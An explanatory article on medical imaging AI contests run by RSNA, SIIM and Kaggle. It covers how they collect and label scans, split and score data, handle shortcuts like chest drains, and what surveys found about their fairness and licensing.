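# Medical imaging AI challenges run by RSNA, SIIM and Kaggle: how they measure, and what they have achieved

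## What an imaging challenge is and who runs them

A medical imaging AI challenge is a public contest in which every entry performs one defined task, such as finding fractures on CT scans of the neck, and the organisers score all entries on the same test data with the same formula. The entries are computer models, now almost always neural networks, that have learned the task from example scans. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a professional society, has run at least one such contest a year since 2017, on subjects from children's hand bones to torn knee ligaments. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), whose members work on the software and data side of radiology, has run a few more. Most of these contests took place on Kaggle, a data-science website owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

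A contest produces a ranking, the winners' code and a labelled dataset that other researchers can download. How much the ranking means depends on choices the organisers made months earlier: which scans to collect, who should label them and how to score a model's answers.

### Why researchers wanted a shared hidden test

Suppose two hospitals each publish a model that detects bleeding on head CT. One reports that its model finds 95% of bleeds, the other 90%. Readers can't tell from these figures which model is better. The first hospital may have tested its model on larger bleeds, used a newer scanner or defined a bleed more loosely, or its researchers may have checked their test results repeatedly while adjusting the model. To compare the models, someone would have to run both on the same scans, which is hard when each hospital keeps its scans and code private.

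*Challenges Related to Artificial Intelligence Research in Medical Imaging* (Prevedello, Halabi and Shih, 2019) describes research as usually serial. One group forms a hypothesis, gets ethical approval, runs the study at its own hospital and publishes. Another group later tries to repeat the result on its own patients. In a contest, many groups work on the same dataset at the same time and discuss it on a forum. During RSNA's first contest, on bone age, more than ten entries outperformed the best published algorithms in under three months.

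The other reason was the cost of preparing the data. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, holds more than 1.2 million labelled pictures. Members of the public could label them because most people can recognise everyday things such as strawberries. Labelling a chest radiograph takes a radiologist, and radiologists are expensive and often disagree. Hospitals must also remove anything that identifies a patient, which can include details in the file's technical header, handwriting on an old film, or a necklace with a name on it. When a society does this work once and shares the results, other groups don't have to repeat it.

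Prevedello and several co-authors had organised the RSNA contests, so they were hardly neutral, but they were fairly frank about the limits of contests. They wrote that contests do not replace ordinary peer-reviewed studies, and that the order of the winners can change with the make-up of the test set or the choice of scoring formula. Entrants have even gained by answering only the easy cases when badly written rules set no penalty for missing answers.

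### One challenge from call to prize

In July 2025 RSNA opened a contest on intracranial aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain that can burst and bleed. The organisers did most of their work before the opening. A planning group from RSNA and three specialist societies decided that entries should determine whether a set of images shows an aneurysm, and in which of 13 places along the arteries. Eighteen hospitals and other sites on five continents supplied scans. Then 65 radiologists from 20 countries marked the aneurysms. Their marks became the reference labels, the answers against which the organisers score an entry. They are also expert labels, because specialists produced them by looking at the images. Other contests have taken some of their labels from written radiology reports.

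The organisers next divided the data. Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset*, give the division exactly. It covers 6,509 image series, a series being one set of images from a single run of the scanner, from 3,848 patients:

| Part of the data | Series | Share | What the teams get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 4,348 | 66.8% | Scans and reference labels |
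| Public test set | 689 | 10.6% | A score during the contest |
| Private test set | 1,472 | 22.6% | A score after the close, which decides the ranking |

All scans of one patient went into the same part of the data. Otherwise a model could do well on a test scan because its training data included other scans of the same patient. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model receives information about the answers that it would not have in a clinic.

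Teams train their models on the first part and submit them. Kaggle runs each submission on the hidden test scans and posts the public score on the leaderboard, a published table of teams ranked by score. A team can then change its model and try again. With enough tries, a team will find changes that happen to help on those 689 series but not on others, so the organisers keep the larger private set back until the end.

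The aneurysm contest closed in October. Volunteer AI experts reviewed the prize-winning solutions to confirm the results, and nine of the 1,147 teams shared $50,000, according to RSNA's *Intracranial Aneurysm Detection AI Challenge Results Announced*. Two of the nine also received an award for clear and well-organised code. RSNA honoured the winners on 1 December at its annual meeting in Chicago. It then released the training series, except for two with severe imaging faults, and added 695 series from three sites that were not part of the contest.

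RSNA's overview page, *AI Challenges*, divides a challenge into a training phase and an evaluation phase. That outline has held since the start, but the way entries are tested has changed. In the 2018 pneumonia contest, entrants ran their own models on test images whose labels RSNA withheld, then submitted the predictions. *Pneumonia Detection in Chest Radiographs* (2018), an entrant's paper, mentions a limit of five submissions a day and a second stage with 3,000 new test images. By the 2026 knee contest, teams submitted the program itself, which had to score every test scan within nine hours and without an internet connection (Kooklan, 2026, *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*). Teams cannot label the test scans by eye under these rules because they never receive them.

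### Four measures of accuracy

Most of what anyone can say about a detection model starts from a table of four counts. Take an invented test set of 1,000 scans, 100 of which show the disease:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Model leaves it unflagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here 90 of 135, or 67%.

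PPV depends on how common the disease is. If the same model reads 1,000 scans, of which only 20 show the disease, then at the same sensitivity and specificity it flags 18 of the 20 and also 49 of the 980 healthy ones. PPV drops to 18 in 67, or about 27%. Contest organisers tend to enrich their datasets, which means including a larger share of diseased cases than occurs in ordinary practice. Rudie, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *The RSNA Abdominal Traumatic Injury CT (RATIC) Dataset* that they asked the hospitals participating in the 2023 abdominal injury contest to do this. If a radiologist used a winning model on ordinary patients, a larger share of its flags would therefore be false alarms than the contest data suggest, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

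The counts also depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. A model normally gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and scans that score above the threshold are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen disease-free one, with a tie counting as half.

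Suppose two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy scans score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased scan scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order in which a model's scores rank the cases, so halving every score would not change it. A hospital therefore can't work out from a high AUC where to set its threshold or how many false alarms would result.

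### The organisers

The Radiology Informatics Council, a volunteer body at RSNA, runs the organization's contests. It usually brings in a specialist society, whose members know the disease and can label the scans. The Society of Thoracic Radiology helped with the pneumonia and pulmonary embolism contests, and the American Society of Neuroradiology helped with several on the head and spine. Members of the American Society of Emergency Radiology and the Society of Abdominal Radiology labelled the scans for the abdominal trauma contest.

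Kaggle provides the online platform for the contests. For the 2018 pneumonia contest, this included a home page, controlled access to the data, a discussion forum and a place to submit results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RSNA launches AI challenge to detect pneumonia on x-rays* (2018), and Kaggle also put up the $30,000 in prizes. The site attracts many data scientists and engineers with no earlier connection to medicine, who compete for its medals and titles as much as for money. Radiologists take part too. Ian Pan, then a medical student, won the pneumonia contest with the radiologist Alexandre Cadrin-Chênevert, and Pan later became the first physician to reach Grandmaster, a rare Kaggle title, as RSNA reported in 2020.

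Kaggle hosted medical contests before any radiology society ran one there. In 2015, entrants graded diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. In 2017, Kaggle's Data Science Bowl asked for models to predict lung cancer from chest CT. It offered $1 million in prizes and drew 1,972 teams, according to Prevedello and colleagues. A year later, RSNA's pneumonia contest drew 1,399 teams with $30,000 in prizes, which suggests that prize money is not the main attraction.

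The first RSNA contest, on pediatric bone age, ran on MedICI, not Kaggle. Imaging Technology News' *RSNA Announces Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2017) named the platform, which uses the CodaLab contest software and came from Jayashree Kalpathy-Cramer and Massachusetts General Hospital. Kalpathy-Cramer's *MedICI Project summary* also lists the contest among those the platform supported. The contest opened in August 2017, and RSNA's own challenge pages date the series from that year. RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard* (August 2026) therefore speaks loosely when it describes the competitions in general as Kaggle-hosted and as going back "more than a decade". The series was nine years old when the article appeared.

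Academic researchers had been running smaller contests for longer. Many are part of the annual conference on Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention (MICCAI), and the website Grand Challenge lists a large number of them. The typical task is segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour pixel by pixel. Drawing an outline takes far longer than recording a yes or no, which may partly explain why the datasets were so small. Among 150 contests up to 2016, the median training set had 15 cases. The entrants are mostly research groups that already work on such methods. The two kinds of contest can overlap, as when RSNA ran its 2021 brain tumour contest as a joint edition of BraTS, a tumour segmentation contest that has been part of MICCAI since 2012.

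### The contests so far

| Year and task | Scans | Sites | Teams | Scoring formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Bone age | 14,236 hand radiographs | 2 | 260 registered, 48 submitted | Mean absolute distance |
| 2018 Pneumonia | About 30,000 chest radiographs | 1 | 1,399 | Mean average precision |
| 2019 Intracranial haemorrhage | 27,861 head CT scans | 3 or 4 | 1,345 | Weighted log loss |
| 2020 Pulmonary embolism | 12,195 chest CT scans | 5 | 784 | Weighted log loss |
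| 2021 Brain tumour | About 8,000 MRI scans | Several | 1,555 | AUC for the genetic task; Dice and Hausdorff distance for segmentation |
| 2022 Cervical spine fracture | 3,112 neck CT scans | 12 | 883 | Weighted log loss |
| 2023 Mammography | About 11,000 in the training set | Programmes in 2 countries | 1,687 | Probabilistic F1 |
| 2023 Abdominal trauma | CT scans of 4,274 patients | 23 | 1,125 | Weighted log loss |
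| 2024 Lumbar spine | MRI scans of 2,697 patients | 8 | 1,874 | Weighted log loss |
| 2025 Aneurysm | 6,509 CT and MRI series | 18 | 1,147 | Weighted AUC |
| 2026 Knee | More than 5,000 MRI exams | 19 | 6,299 | Mean of 12 AUCs |

Mean absolute distance is the average error in estimated bone age, in months. Log loss penalizes confident wrong answers, average precision rewards boxes drawn in the right place, and F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV). Dice measures how much two outlined regions overlap, and Hausdorff distance measures how far apart their edges are. Because the scoring formula has changed often and the disease has changed every time, comparing winning scores from one year to the next can't show progress.

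The scan counts also need care because the unit varies. A patient can have several series, and *Disc-Centric Contrastive Learning for Lumbar Spine Severity Grading* (2026) reports 8,593 lumbar series from those 2,697 patients. For mammography, MedImaging's *RSNA AI Challenge Models Can Independently Interpret Mammograms* gives a figure for the training data only. The haemorrhage total comes from *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which names three source institutions, while other lists add a hospital network in Toronto. When RSNA launched the knee contest, it reported more than 5,000 training exams from 16 sites. It now reports more than 5,000 exams in the whole dataset, from 19 sites. Kooklan counted 4,407 training studies, which fits the later description better.

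"Teams" can mean everyone who signed up or only those who finished, and the two counts can differ widely. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (Halabi, Prevedello and colleagues, 2018) recorded 260 registrations, but only 48 users uploaded anything, and RSNA reports 37 teams. The final test set was also small, at 200 radiographs. From 2018 to 2025, turnout fluctuated between roughly 800 and 1,900 teams, and the 2024 lumbar contest set a record, according to AuntMinnie's *RSNA names winners of lumbar spine AI challenge*. The knee contest then drew more than three times as many teams. Its $77,000 prize fund was also the largest that RSNA has announced, and for the first time part of the money went to models that were fast as well as accurate.

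SIIM's contests follow the same pattern. In 2019, SIIM and the American College of Radiology held a contest on pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Entrants had to outline the air on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health, and their outlines were scored by Dice overlap. More than 1,400 teams took part, but only 352 submitted results in the evaluation phase, according to Radiology Business' *ACR, SIIM celebrate winners of AI challenge*.

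In 2020 SIIM and the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a contest outside radiology, asking for models that recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. The training set had 33,126 images from 2,056 patients, the scoring formula was AUC, and about 3,300 teams entered. In 2021 SIIM, RSNA and FISABIO, a Spanish health research foundation, ran a contest on signs of COVID-19 in chest radiographs, with 1,305 teams and average precision as the scoring formula. RSNA includes this contest in its list of past and current challenges, which therefore has twelve entries, one more than the table above.

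## Choosing the question and collecting the scans

A contest needs a question with a fixed set of answers that the organisers can mark right or wrong. This is narrower than the task of a radiologist reading a CT scan after a car crash, who looks for anything wrong with the patient. For the 2023 abdominal trauma contest, RSNA and its partner societies asked for five answers per patient. Entries had to rate the liver, the spleen and the kidneys as healthy, mildly injured or severely injured. They also had to give the probability of an injury to the bowel or its mesentery (the tissue that carries its blood vessels) and of active extravasation (blood leaking from a vessel).

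Surgeons grade injuries to these solid organs from I to V, but radiologists often disagree about the exact grade. Rudie and colleagues therefore merged grades I to III into "low" and grades IV and V into "high". This split has some clinical meaning, because patients with high-grade injuries more often need surgery or a procedure inside the blood vessels.

The scans also show fractures, pools of clotted blood and injuries to the lower chest. The organisers left these unlabelled to concentrate on the most critical findings, so an entry could win without detecting any spinal fractures. Entries to RSNA's 2026 knee contest had to give twelve answers per exam, which is closer to a full reading but still limited to a fixed list.

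Even a single finding can cover cases that look quite different. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subgroups on which a model may do badly without much effect on its average. One of the paper's examples is a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, which caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, presumably those where a doctor would most want help. The problem was worse with a vaguer label. On limb radiographs labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", another model had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

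A radiologist had to sort the test cases into subgroups by hand to find these gaps. That is much less work than relabelling a training set, so contest organisers could do it too, but they would have to decide in advance which subgroups matter.

### A question that the scans may not answer

The organisers of the 2021 brain tumour contest asked entrants to predict MGMT promoter methylation, which no radiologist can judge by looking at a scan. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer, and the usual drug against it, temozolomide, damages the tumour's DNA. An enzyme called MGMT repairs that damage. In about half of patients, small chemical tags (methyl groups) on the MGMT gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches the gene on, keep it inactive, and the drug works better. *Is it Possible to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation from Brain Tumor MRI* (Saeed, Hardan and colleagues, 2022) cites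 a median survival of 21.7 months with methylation and 12.7 months without.

Doctors determine the methylation status from a piece of the tumour, which has to be removed surgically. *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (2021), the organisers' paper, explains that they asked about the status because it can influence the choice of treatment. If an MRI scan revealed it, some patients might avoid a biopsy.

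Earlier work looked promising. In *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) found seven studies with accuracies from 62% to 94.7%, but none had more than 262 patients. The contest offered labelled scans of 585 patients. The winning entry had an AUC of 0.62 on the hidden test set, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Saeed and colleagues then asked whether better methods would help. In their 2022 study they retrained the winner's network design, a small one called ResNet-10, from ten random starting points and tested it on 117 patients held back from training. The five results in their main table ranged from 0.54 to 0.59. The training loss settled near 0.7, about the log loss of a model that answers "50%" for every patient (−ln(0.5), or 0.69). A larger network reached an AUC of 0.83 on its training patients but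 0.54 on others, so it had mostly memorised its training patients.

Saeed, Ridzuan and colleagues (2023), in *MGMT promoter methylation status prediction using MRI scans?*, divided the patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing. With ResNet-10 and two larger versions of it, the average AUC levelled off at about 0.62. They then trained these and two other families of networks on versions of the same scans that the organisers had already aligned and cleaned for the tumour-outlining part of the contest. The best average was 0.63, so a fault in their own image preparation is unlikely to explain the low AUC. They also trained ResNet-10 on lung nodules, and it separated the two classes easily.

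Kim and colleagues added 400 new patients from Seoul National University Hospital. They trained 420 models, varying the hospital data, the network, the type of MRI image and the random starting point. For 60% of the models, the test AUC did not differ significantly from 0.5. On the Seoul patients, the contest's winning model had an AUC of 0.56 and the runner-up 0.51. This test was slightly unfair to both models because about a quarter of the Seoul patients had gliomas other than glioblastoma.

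The 2022 study by Saeed and colleagues concludes that there seems to be no connection between the scans and the gene, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. If a model only guessed, its AUC over 585 patients would usually fall between 0.45 and 0.55, and the averages in the 2023 study lie above that range. Something in this collection may therefore correlate weakly with methylation. It could be tumour biology, but a model might also pick up traces of where a scan came from, because the contest data pooled several older collections. In either case, the signal is far too weak to replace a biopsy. Saeed and colleagues agree, but leave open the possibility that new data or other markers might do better.

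If the scans don't contain the answer, a leaderboard ranks teams by chance, and a second test set would put them in a different order. In a hypothetical test set of 100 patients, half of them methylated, a guessing model would have an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If 1,555 teams, the number that entered in 2021, each submitted an independent guess, the best would score about 0.69. Real entries share methods, so their scores would spread less.

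The contest was still useful, because the failure of 1,555 teams to come near the published accuracies is better evidence against those accuracies than one laboratory's failure, which the laboratory might never publish. Researchers are still studying the question. Alyahya, Alruwayqi and Alqarni (2025), in *Multi-View MRI Approach for Classification of MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma Patients*, built a new model on the contest data that combines three viewing directions. *The Multi-View Paradigm Shift in MRI Radiomics* (2025) tests a related idea on patients from a single hospital, and acknowledges that earlier results have consistently dropped on patients from elsewhere.

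### Recruiting hospitals and removing identities

The question in the abdominal trauma contest could be answered from scans, but it was hard to get comparable ones from 23 hospitals and other institutions in 14 countries. The organisers began with a survey, and Rudie and colleagues report that practice varied widely. Some hospitals scanned only the abdomen and pelvis, while others scanned from skull to toes. They also differed in slice thickness and in how long they waited to scan after injecting contrast dye, which determines whether the arteries or the veins stand out.

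The organisers accepted most scanning protocols because strict rules would have given a tidy but much smaller dataset. A scan had to use contrast dye, show the whole liver and have slices no thicker than 5 mm. Patients had to be at least 18 and could not already have had abdominal surgery for the injury. *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets* (Kitamura, Prevedello, Colak and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off more generally, with organisers having to clean the data until hospitals are comparable while keeping it close enough to daily practice that a model has a chance of working there.

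Each hospital searched its own archive in a different way. The University of Utah looked for phrases such as "shattered kidney" in its reports, but ran no search for liver injuries because it saw plenty of them anyway. China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan started from diagnosis codes in its trauma registry. Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia ran eight searches over a network of 15 hospitals. At least five institutions, in Chile, Germany, Türkiye and the United States, left out patients whose reports were equivocal. Those patients were probably among the hardest to diagnose, so the remaining cases are likely somewhat easier than those an emergency department sees.

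The hospitals removed patients' identities under their own privacy rules, many of them using RSNA's Anonymizer software. In Philadelphia, the software also deleted scanned documents stored among the images. The Taiwanese hospital replaced names, birthdays and identity numbers with codes that nobody can convert back.

The organisers then made a second pass. A CT file has a header with dozens of fields, and each manufacturer and hospital fills them in differently. The organisers kept only the fields that a model needs, such as pixel spacing and image position, rather than trying to find every field that might identify someone. They replaced the remaining identifying codes and recorded every age above 89 as "90+", as US health privacy law requires.

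Software cropped the scans to the region between the middle of the heart and the top of the thighs. A radiologist checked the results and removed series with too little of the liver, heavy motion blur or the wrong timing of the dye. Some whole-body scans still showed more of the chest than intended.

### Enrichment and the split

Most trauma patients who have an abdominal CT do not have an injured organ. The organisers therefore asked each site for a set of scans in which half the patients had at least one of the listed injuries. The rest were to be split evenly between patients with normal scans and patients with other injuries, such as fractures, so that a model could not succeed just by recognising a badly hurt patient.

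The hospitals fell well short of the target. Of 4,274 patients, 1,316 (31%) had a listed injury, and only two of the 23 sites passed 50%. One site sent 348 scans with 17 injured patients, and another sent 38 scans with none. These differences matter because a model may be able to recognise a hospital from its images and use that hospital's injury rate to predict whether a patient is injured, which would not help at a hospital outside the dataset.

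Each patient contributed one exam, and all of a patient's series stayed in the same part of the split. The organisers balanced the training and test sets by type of injury, hospital, age group and sex, with some exceptions. They put all cases from the site without injuries into training, along with every scan that had hand-corrected organ outlines. They also moved some patients with bowel injuries from the test set to training because so few patients had them.

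Rudie and colleagues keep the make-up of the two test sets confidential, but subtracting the training set from their totals gives the combined figures. The training set has 910 injured patients among 3,147, which leaves 406 among 1,127, or 36%, in the public and private test sets together. Only 62 patients in the test sets have bowel injuries, compared with 71 in the training set, so missing a few of the 62 can lower the measured sensitivity for bowel injury by several percentage points.

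Balancing by hospital is sensible for comparing entries fairly, but it means that almost every hospital in the test set also supplied training scans. The private score therefore measures how well a model does on new patients from hospitals that supplied its training scans, and any shortcut that relies on recognising the hospital will work as well in the test as in training.

### Shortcuts, and the case of the chest drain

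The organisers of the trauma contest left out delayed images, partly to prevent such tricks. Some hospitals take these extra images several minutes after the dye injection, when the dye has reached the urinary tract, to look for leaks from the kidney. Doctors tend to order them when they already suspect a kidney injury, so a model could learn to link delayed images with injury without detecting any damage in the kidney itself. The organisers also excluded them because most sites did not take them routinely. Some kidney injuries are harder to grade without them.

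Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut, meaning a feature that occurs alongside the disease in the data but isn't a sign of it. The best-known example in radiology is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a large pneumothorax by letting the trapped air out. The tube is often easier to see on a radiograph than the air, so a model that has learned to find tubes will do well on treated patients. These patients need the model least, because someone has already found their pneumothorax.

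Oakden-Rayner and colleagues came across the problem while reviewing the mistakes of a published type of model on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health, which also supplied the images for SIIM's 2019 pneumothorax contest. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A radiologist then marked the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The pattern also appeared when software grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features. In a low-error group, 84% of the images had a drain, compared with 17% in a high-error group.

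Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested how bad the effect can get, using the SIIM contest images and CheXpert, a separate collection of chest radiographs. In their training sets, 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. They tested their models separately on "aligned" patients, who had both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, and "misaligned" patients, who had only one of the two. On CheXpert, a standard network had an AUC of 0.995 for aligned patients and 0.23 for misaligned ones. In the misaligned group, the network therefore usually ranked patients who had only a drain above patients who had only a pneumothorax.

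Kina and Petersen observe that the model's scores are, in a sense, reasonable. If 75% of the training patients with drains have a pneumothorax, a drain alone justifies a score of 0.75. Their remedy is to adjust the scores in each group to what they would be if the disease were equally common in both. If that shared rate is 50%, they divide the odds in the drain group by 3, because a 75% rate means odds of 3 to 1. A score of 0.75 then becomes 0.5. If only 25% of patients without a drain have the disease, they multiply the odds in that group by 3, and a score of 0.5 rises to 0.75.

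After the adjustment, the CheXpert network had an AUC of 0.73 in both groups, so it had learned something about pneumothorax itself, which its use of the drain had hidden. On the SIIM images, the adjusted network also did better than every other method tested. The adjustment works only if a person or another model records whether each new patient has a drain. Each test set had only 100 images.

Kina and Petersen skewed their training data on purpose, so their experiment does not show that entries in the SIIM contest relied on drains. But the skew was plausible, because 80% of the cases Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked had a drain. The contest asked for an outline of the air, which is harder to get right from a drain alone than a yes-or-no answer. But an entry first had to decide whether there was any air to outline, and a visible drain could sway that decision. Contest organisers could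 check whether entries relied on drains by marking them in the test set and publishing a separate score for patients without them.

A model's reliance on a shortcut can also look like sex bias. Researchers had noticed that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the difference in AUC on CheXpert was significant with the natural mix of patients, but not when the same share of men and women in the test set had drains. An audit by sex alone would have found the gap but missed much of its cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that checks of this sort depend on what hospitals record, so they miss unrecorded differences in the image signal.

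### Whose scans are they?

Broad collection helps with some of these problems, but few contests manage it. The most thorough count is *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025). It covers 249 biomedical imaging challenges from 2018 to 2023 (its methods section gives 241), with 458 tasks, each ranked separately. Two observers from a pool of 30 independently checked each challenge, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Several of the researchers run challenges themselves, and the group that oversees challenges at the MICCAI conference helped to start the study.

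They found that 70% of tasks used data from the United States. China followed with 16%, Germany with 13%, and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with 10% each. Compared with where people live, the continents look like this (a task can use data from several, so the shares add up to more than 100%):

| Continent | Share of world population | Share of tasks with data from there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
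| North America | 4.7% | 75.3% | 15.9 |
| Europe | 9.6% | 75.8% | 7.9 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.4 |
| Asia | 59.6% | 28.4% | 0.5 |
| South America | 8.4% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Africa | 17.2% | 1.0% | 0.1 |

The typical task used data from a single centre. MRI was the most common type of image and the brain the most common organ. Among MRI, CT and ultrasound, MRI's share was more than four times as large as in US practice, and ultrasound's was about one-sixth as large. Reinke and colleagues suggest that organisers often choose what is easy to collect and measure over what patients most need. This explanation fits the pattern, but they could not test it.

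The contests also differed in size. The median task had 288 training cases and 102 test cases. By venue, the medians were:

| Venue | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| MICCAI | 276 | 100 |
| ISBI, another imaging conference | 400 | 113 |
| RSNA | 1,251 | 570 |
| NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | 2,320 | 1,311 |

Many tasks left out basic facts about the patients and scanners. Only 26% gave any information on patients' age, and 5% gave enough detail to be useful. Only 30% reported sex, 43% did not report the type of scanner, and half did not state which patients were eligible. Without these details, nobody can check whether a model works less well for a group such as older women, or whether a hospital's patients resemble those in the dataset.

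Access and licensing were further problems. Organisers had made 81% of the datasets public, but 38% required registration and 20% required the organisers' approval. Only 41% had an unambiguous licence. Among the 398 tasks whose terms Reinke and colleagues could interpret, 80% had at least one inconsistency. In 20% of tasks, different sources gave different licences for the same data. Another 16% had no licence that could be found, and without one, reuse may not be legal. The licences for another 18% forbade "derivatives", and lawyers have not settled whether a trained model is one. In 8%, the licence was still available but the data were not.

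The 80% figure includes tasks whose only fault was requiring users to register before downloading data under a restrictive licence, which can be lawful and may protect patients. The researchers classed 38% as potentially non-compliant, and they stress that they are describing practices, not giving legal rulings.

RSNA's recent collections address part of this criticism. The 2019 haemorrhage scans came from Stanford, São Paulo and Philadelphia, according to AuntMinnie's *Collaboration yields brain CT hemorrhage dataset*. The 2023 trauma contest had scans from 23 sites on six continents, and for the 2026 knee contest RSNA collected exams with reports in a dozen languages. Rudie and colleagues also publish the age range, sex and number of injuries for every site, which is much more detail than most datasets in the survey provide.

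The trauma dataset still has gaps in its coverage. Morocco is the only African country in it, and neither India nor mainland China contributed. The sites are mostly university and large city hospitals, because taking part requires a searchable archive and staff with spare time. About 69% of the patients are men, perhaps because men are more often seriously injured.

The released tables list each patient's age and sex but not the hospital. Leaving out the hospital protects the contributors, but it stops outside researchers from checking whether a model fails at a particular site, even though the variety of sites is the dataset's main strength. The licence permits only non-commercial use, a restriction that Reinke and colleagues found to be common.

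## How the reference labels are made

Wear in the lower back can narrow the spaces that nerves run through, a condition called stenosis. Entries to RSNA's 2024 lumbar spine contest had to grade this narrowing in five places at each of five levels of the spine, which made 25 grades per patient. The five places are the spinal canal in the middle, the left and right neural foramina (the openings through which nerves leave the spine), and the left and right subarticular recesses, which nerves pass through just before they leave. For 2,697 patients, this came to nearly 67,000 grades.

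Radiologists assign these grades by eye. *The RSNA Lumbar Degenerative Imaging Spine Classification (LumbarDISC) Dataset* (Richards, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which agreement on stenosis ranged from poor to substantial. The organisers therefore had to get many volunteers to apply the same standard, and then decide what to do when they still disagreed.

### From instruction manual to final grade

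The organisers wrote a manual that defined each grade, based on published grading systems, and made a short instructional video. RSNA then emailed the members of a neuroradiology society and a spine radiology society to recruit volunteers. Volunteers had to be either neuroradiologists or musculoskeletal radiologists who often read lumbar MRI, or second-year neuroradiology fellows.

Each volunteer graded ten practice patients (250 grades), and the organisers compared the results with grades that the neuroradiologists on their committee had agreed on. Volunteers who matched at least 60% of the grades for one type of location (canal, foramina or recesses) could start work on that type. The organisers gave each person only one type at a time, which they found faster and less error-prone than having people switch. Volunteers chose how many patients to read, and a public scoreboard ranked them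 as an incentive.

A committee member marked the lowest disc on every scan before the volunteers began labeling. Some people have one more or one fewer lumbar vertebra than usual, so two careful readers can count differently and assign the same narrowing to different levels. Teams also received the marks, so that their models would not lose points for miscounting.

The volunteers used four grades: normal, mild, moderate and severe. After the volunteers had read every patient's images once, the organisers merged normal and mild. Richards and colleagues say the merger was meant to increase agreement. Entries therefore gained nothing by distinguishing a healthy level from a mildly narrowed one. This probably matters little clinically, since mild narrowing seldom leads to surgery.

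The organisers then split the patients into a training set of 1,981, a public test set of 272 and a private test set of 444. The training patients kept their single reading. For the 716 test patients, more radiologists graded each location until two readings matched, which took one to three extra readings. Because there are only three grades, at least two of any four readings must match. But if the first three readings all differ, the fourth reader alone decides the label.

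Finally, the organisers ran scripts to find labelling errors, such as a grade for the left side with its marker on the right, or a marker far from where it should be. They checked each flagged case by hand and corrected or removed it.

The test sets also have a larger share of patients with severe narrowing than the training set. Severe narrowing is rare at the top two levels and fairly uncommon at the bottom one. To test models on severe disease at every level, the organisers asked three hospitals to search for more of these cases and put a larger share of them in the test sets. Richards and colleagues report that 50% of training patients, 54% of public test patients and 78% of private test patients had severe narrowing somewhere. A model that learned the rate of severe narrowing from the training set would therefore underestimate it in the private test set, which decided the ranking.

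### The same steps for pulmonary embolism

The 2020 contest on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, had used a similar procedure. *The RSNA Pulmonary Embolism CT Dataset* (Colak, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) reports that 650 people answered a survey, and the organisers invited 190 who had specialist training in chest imaging or spent most of their time on it. Those invited had to label 20 practice scans, and 86 people reached the pass mark of 65%. One radiologist had set the correct answers, so the test partly measured agreement with that radiologist.

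One volunteer labelled each training scan, and three labelled each test scan without seeing one another's answers. If the three reached no majority, or if their labels contradicted each other, one of two senior chest radiologists decided. This happened in 185 of 2,810 test cases, or about 7%. The same two radiologists reviewed 217 training cases, mostly because the labels were incomplete or inconsistent, for example when a volunteer had marked a clot on an image but recorded no location. A training label that was wrong but consistent would not have been noticed, because there was no second reading to compare it with.

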